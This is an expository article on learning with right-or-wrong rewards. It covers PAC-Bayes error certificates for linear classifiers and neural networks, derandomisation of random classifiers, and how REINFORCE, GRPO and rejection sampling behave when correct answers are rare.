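Suppose there are two labels and the model gives the correct one the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. Replace the loss with a reward of 1 for a correct draw and 0 for a wrong one, so that the expected reward is $p$. Its slope in the score is

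$$\frac{dp}{ds} = p(1-p),$$

which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.001 at $p = 0.001$. The estimate from one draw equals $1-p$ if the draw is correct and 0 otherwise. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ times its mean. At $p = 0.001$ that ratio is about 32, and it takes about 1,000 draws to bring the typical error down to the size of the gradient.

Learning stalls near $p = 0$ because the true gradient is tiny and its estimate is almost always zero. If the correct label is known, cross-entropy avoids both problems. Its slope has size $1 - p$, which is $0.999$ at $p = 0.001$, and computing it requires no random sampling.

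A baseline removes only the second problem, and only in special cases. With a baseline of 1, every wrong draw gives the estimate $p$, and the standard deviation falls to 3% of the mean. This works because there are only two labels, so a wrong draw reveals the right one. With thousands of possible outputs, a wrong draw rules out only one of them.

### A PAC-Bayes bound

A randomised classifier also needs a guarantee on new data. PAC-Bayes bounds provide one, and Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, describes them as a generalisation of the union bound to any parameter set, finite or infinite. David McAllester proved the first ones in the late 1990s. A later form, which Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, state for any bounded loss, reads as follows for the zero-one loss. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training sample,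 every distribution $Q$ satisfies

$$E_{w\sim Q}[F(w)] \le E_{w\sim Q}[f(w)] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

- $P$, the prior, is a distribution over classifiers that the user fixes before seeing the sample. The bound holds even if $P$ is a poor guess.
- $Q$, the posterior, is the distribution from which the classifier draws its weights. It may depend on the sample in any way.
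- The left side is the expected error rate on new data, and the first term on the right is the expected error rate on the $n$ training examples.
- $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\ln(Q(w)/P(w))$ over draws from $Q$. It is zero if $Q = P$ and large if $Q$ concentrates where $P$ has little probability.

If the prior is uniform over a million classifiers and $Q$ always picks the same one, the divergence of $Q$ from the prior is $\ln 10^6 \approx 13.8$. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the error bar is 3.3 percentage points, close to the 3.0 from the union bound in the first section. If $Q$ is instead uniform over 100,000 of these classifiers that are equally good, the divergence is $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ and the error bar falls to 2.3 points.

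The distribution that minimises the bound has an explicit form. Write $A$ for the numerator under the square root. For any $\xi > 0$,

$$\sqrt{\frac{A}{2n}} \le \frac{A}{\xi} + \frac{\xi}{8n},$$

with equality at $\xi = \sqrt{8nA}$. Minimising the bound over $Q$ is therefore the same as minimising $E_Q[f] + A/\xi + \xi/(8n)$ over both $Q$ and $\xi$. For a fixed $\xi$, only $E_Q[f] + \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)/\xi$ depends on $Q$. Let $Q_\xi$ be the Gibbs distribution, whose density is proportional to $P(w)\,e^{-\xi f(w)}$. Substituting its definition gives

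$$E_Q[f] + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)}{\xi} = \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_\xi)}{\xi} - \frac{1}{\xi}\ln E_P\big[e^{-\xi f}\big].$$

The last term does not involve $Q$, and the divergence before it reaches its minimum, zero, when $Q = Q_\xi$. So the minimiser is a Gibbs distribution, the kind that Langevin sampling approximates. The plateaus of $f$ do not matter here, because the formula uses only the values of $f$. But drawing from $Q_\xi$ may be very slow, as it was for Langevin sampling.

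### Linear classifiers with Gaussian weights

In practice, researchers restrict $Q$ to distributions that are easy to draw from. For a halfspace, let $P$ be a standard Gaussian centred at zero and $Q$ the same Gaussian centred at $w$. The expected training error then has the closed form in $\Phi$ from the previous section, the divergence is $\frac12\|w\|^2$, and both are differentiable in $w$. *PAC-Bayesian Learning and Domain Adaptation* (2012) recounts that Germain and co-authors proposed in 2009 to minimise a slightly tighter bound of this kind by gradient descent.

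The divergence penalises long $w$, which stops gradient descent from undoing the smoothing by increasing $\|w\|$ indefinitely. Suppose there are 10,000 training examples, each with a margin of 0.1 when $w$ and the example are scaled to length 1. With $\|w\| = 10$ the bound is 21%, mostly from training error. With $\|w\| = 20$ it is 12%, and with $\|w\| = 30$ it rises to 15%, nearly all of it from the divergence.

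*PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers* (2015) compares the resulting trade-off to that of a support vector machine. The loss $\Phi$ is not convex, so gradient descent may stop at a poor local minimum. The certificate is valid wherever gradient descent stops, because the theorem holds for every $Q$ simultaneously.

### Certified error rates for neural networks

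Uniform convergence normally gives error bounds above 100% for neural networks. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used PAC-Bayes to obtain much lower ones. They trained networks with between 326,000 and 2.4 million weights on 55,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, labelled as 0–4 or 5–9. After ordinary training, they gave each weight its own Gaussian and adjusted the means and variances by gradient descent on the bound, with the logistic loss in place of the zero-one loss. They centred the prior at the random initial weights, which do not depend on the data.

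The certified error rates were between 16.1% and 22.3%, while the random networks misclassified about 3.4% of test images. The network certified at 16.1% had a training error of 2.8% and a divergence of 5,144, for which the formula above would give about 24%. Dziugaite and Roy used a sharper version, which has a smaller error bar when the training error is close to zero. On random labels, where there was nothing to learn, the bound exceeded 100%, as expected.

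Progress with priors that ignore the data has been limited. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, certified an error rate of at most 31.5% on MNIST with all ten digits. On CIFAR-10 they certified 73.8%, where random guessing among the ten classes gives 90%. They also targeted the zero-one loss by estimating, during training, how much the zero-one risk changes per unit of cross-entropy and rescaling the cross-entropy gradient accordingly. With one of their objectives, this lowered the MNIST certificate from 35.6% to 32.5%.

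Certificates improve greatly if the prior comes from part of the training data and the bound uses only the rest. Bazinet and colleagues trained a network on 20% of MNIST, or 60–70% of CIFAR-10, and centred the prior on that network. Their certificates for random networks were 2.3% on MNIST and 14.0% on CIFAR-10. The divergences between posterior and prior were only 4.7 and 1.6, so the posterior had hardly moved. García-Pérez and colleagues object that on harder tasks this approach amounts to an ordinary split into training and test data. A table in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) supports them. In nearly every comparison, testing the prior's mean network on the held-out examples gave a tighter certificate. For a 15-layer network on CIFAR-10, it gave 15.6% instead of 16.7%.

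Two recent methods certify ordinary fixed networks without PAC-Bayes. In one, Bazinet and colleagues train a second network on a random part of the data, test it on the rest, and add to its test error the rate at which the two networks disagree on unlabelled images. This is valid because the first network can be wrong only where the second is wrong or the two disagree.

Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, train five copies of a network, each without a fifth of the data. They add up three rates, each with its error bar. The first is the error of a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses a copy's last-layer features. The second is how often that classifier disagrees with the copy, and the third is how often the copy disagrees with the full network.

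| Certified classifier | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random network, prior chosen without data | 31.5% | 73.8% |
| Random network, prior trained on part of the data | 2.3% | 14.0% |
| Fixed network, second network plus disagreement | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Fixed network, five copies and nearest neighbours | 2.6% | 12.4% |

The network with the 12.4% certificate has a test error of 4.3%. Göring and colleagues also obtain a certificate of 44.6% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. All three of the stronger methods depend on examples held out from some stage of training, so they measure good performance more than they explain it.

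### Replacing the random classifier with a fixed one

A doctor or a bank usually needs one consistent answer per case. The simplest fixed replacement is the majority vote, which predicts the label that the random classifier gives more than half the time. Wherever the vote is wrong, the random classifier is wrong with probability at least one half, so

$$F(\text{vote}) \le 2\,E_{w\sim Q}[F(w)].$$

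A certificate of 3% for the random classifier thus becomes 6% for the vote. For a halfspace with Gaussian weights, the vote is the same as the halfspace with the mean weights $w$, because the random score is Gaussian and centred at the score of $w$, so it has the same sign as that score more than half the time. For a neural network, the score is not linear in the weights, so the network with the mean weights may disagree with the vote.

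The factor of 2 is often pessimistic. Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, start from an exact identity that holds for any fixed classifier $h$. Let $a$ be the error rate of the random classifier on the inputs that $h$ gets right, and $b$ its error rate on those that $h$ gets wrong. Then $E_Q[F] = b\,F(h) + a\,(1-F(h))$, and if $a \ne b$,

$$F(h) = \frac{E_Q[F] - a}{b - a}.$$

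With $E_Q[F] = 12\%$, $a = 5\%$ and $b = 75\%$, the fixed classifier's risk is 10%, while the factor of 2 only bounds it by 24%. It is hard to find lower bounds on $a$ and $b$. For weighted votes, Leblanc and Germain get them from the most even split of the voters' weights. On a data set about adults' incomes, their bound on the risk was 23.2%, compared with 46.9% from the factor of 2. But the classifier with the best bound had a test error of 21.7%, while one trained with another bound had a test error of 15.8%.

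Other approaches have different limitations. The method in *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) certifies a single classifier drawn once from $Q$, but the user can't choose which one. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) covers the network with the mean weights, but it is suited to smooth losses, which excludes the zero-one loss. Bazinet and colleagues can transfer a certificate from a random network to a fixed one by adding the rate at which the two networks disagree. On CIFAR-10, this raised the certificate from 14.0% to 28.1%.

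### Right-or-wrong rewards for language models

Language models produce random outputs because they usually draw each word from a probability distribution. Developers train them on mathematics and programming with a reward of 1 if an automatic check accepts the answer and 0 if it does not. For a question $x$, the expected reward is the total probability $p$ of all correct answers, which equals one minus the expected zero-one loss.

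Most training methods of this kind draw $M$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_M$, give each a weight $Z_i$ that depends on the rewards, and update

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\eta}{M}\big(Z_1g_1 + \dots + Z_Mg_M\big),$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the log-probability that the model gives to answer $y_i$, and $\eta$ is the step size. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that for several popular choices of $Z_i$ the average update is the gradient of $h(p)$ for some increasing function $h$.

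If $Z_i$ is the reward itself, the method is REINFORCE and $h(p) = p$. Rejection sampling draws answers until one is correct, then raises that answer's log-probability. Its average update is $\nabla p/p$, the gradient of $\ln p$. If a question has only one correct answer, $-\ln p$ is the cross-entropy.

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used method, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. A right-or-wrong reward has standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so in a very large group the average update is

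$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\,\big).$$

This leaves out two parts of the full algorithm described in *Prioritizing the Best* (2026). One limits how much the objective can improve from changing an answer's probability in one round, and the other penalises moving away from a reference model.

For a single question, or a model flexible enough to answer every question perfectly, all these functions have the same maximiser. Otherwise the choice can matter. Suppose one model answers two questions correctly with probabilities 90% and 10%, and another with 50% and 45%. The first has the higher average accuracy, 50% against 47.5%, but the second has the higher average $\ln p$. Maximising the logarithm can therefore lower accuracy, just as a calibrated surrogate can pick the wrong classifier in a restricted class. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any $h$ over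 $h(p) = p$, and they compare the choice to that between logistic and hinge loss.

### Variance and exploration

The rescaled objectives look much easier to maximize from a low starting point. In the two-label example with exact gradients and a step size of 0.1, raising $p$ from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 10,000 steps for $h(p) = p$, 630 for the arcsine and 80 for the logarithm.

But a method that has to sample answers does not have the exact gradient. At $p = 0.001$, rejection sampling needs 1,000 draws on average to find one correct answer. REINFORCE with one draw per step does nothing after a wrong answer and raises the log-probability of a correct one. On a single question, the two algorithms therefore make the same updates in the same order. Both need roughly 10,000 draws, and the only difference is that a step with the logarithm is one correct answer instead of one draw.

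Small groups also remove most of the rescaling. For $p = 0.001$, Davis and Recht's formulas for finite groups give the following average factors by which each method multiplies $\nabla p$.

| Method | Ideal factor | Factor with 8 answers per group |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 32 | 2.6 |
| Rejection sampling, skipping groups with no correct answer | 1,000 | 8 |

GRPO makes no update when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong. With 8 answers per group and $p = 0.001$, 99.2% of groups contain no correct answer. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) therefore favours questions with $p$ near one half, since at $p = 0.5$ only 0.8% of groups of 8 are all right or all wrong. *Knapsack RL* (2025) instead varies the number of answers drawn per question. On average, it takes 3 draws to see both a right and a wrong answer at $p = 0.5$, but about 1,000 at $p = 0.001$.

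Experiments show the same dependence on the starting point. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a video model that already solved 66.1% of mazes reached 72.9% after 1,000 training steps with a right-or-wrong reward. The same reward gave little useful signal on two harder puzzles, which the model almost never solved at first. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) reports that 83% of sampled answers received no reward on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a model with 14 billion parameters was trained to fix real software bugs. Only about 5% of its attempts passed any test, and it gained no new ability to fix bugs even after the developers had stabilized training.

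Davis and Recht conclude that if neither the model nor its developers can produce correct answers, no version of these algorithms can make progress. The remedies that work give the model successes to learn from another source. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) studies a task that the base model never solves. The standard methods tested in the paper left the success rate at zero, but the model began to learn when easier problems, which it could sometimes solve, were mixed in.

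Hints are another remedy. In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), the model first tries without help and then revises its failed answers with guidance. If $s$ is the success rate of a guided revision, $K$ unguided and $K_g$ guided attempts produce at least one correct answer with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^K(1-s)^{K_g}.$$

With $p = 0.001$, $s = 0.1$ and four attempts of each kind, this is 35%, compared with 0.8% for eight unguided attempts. The gain comes entirely from the information in the hints, and there is no gain if $s$ is no larger than $p$.
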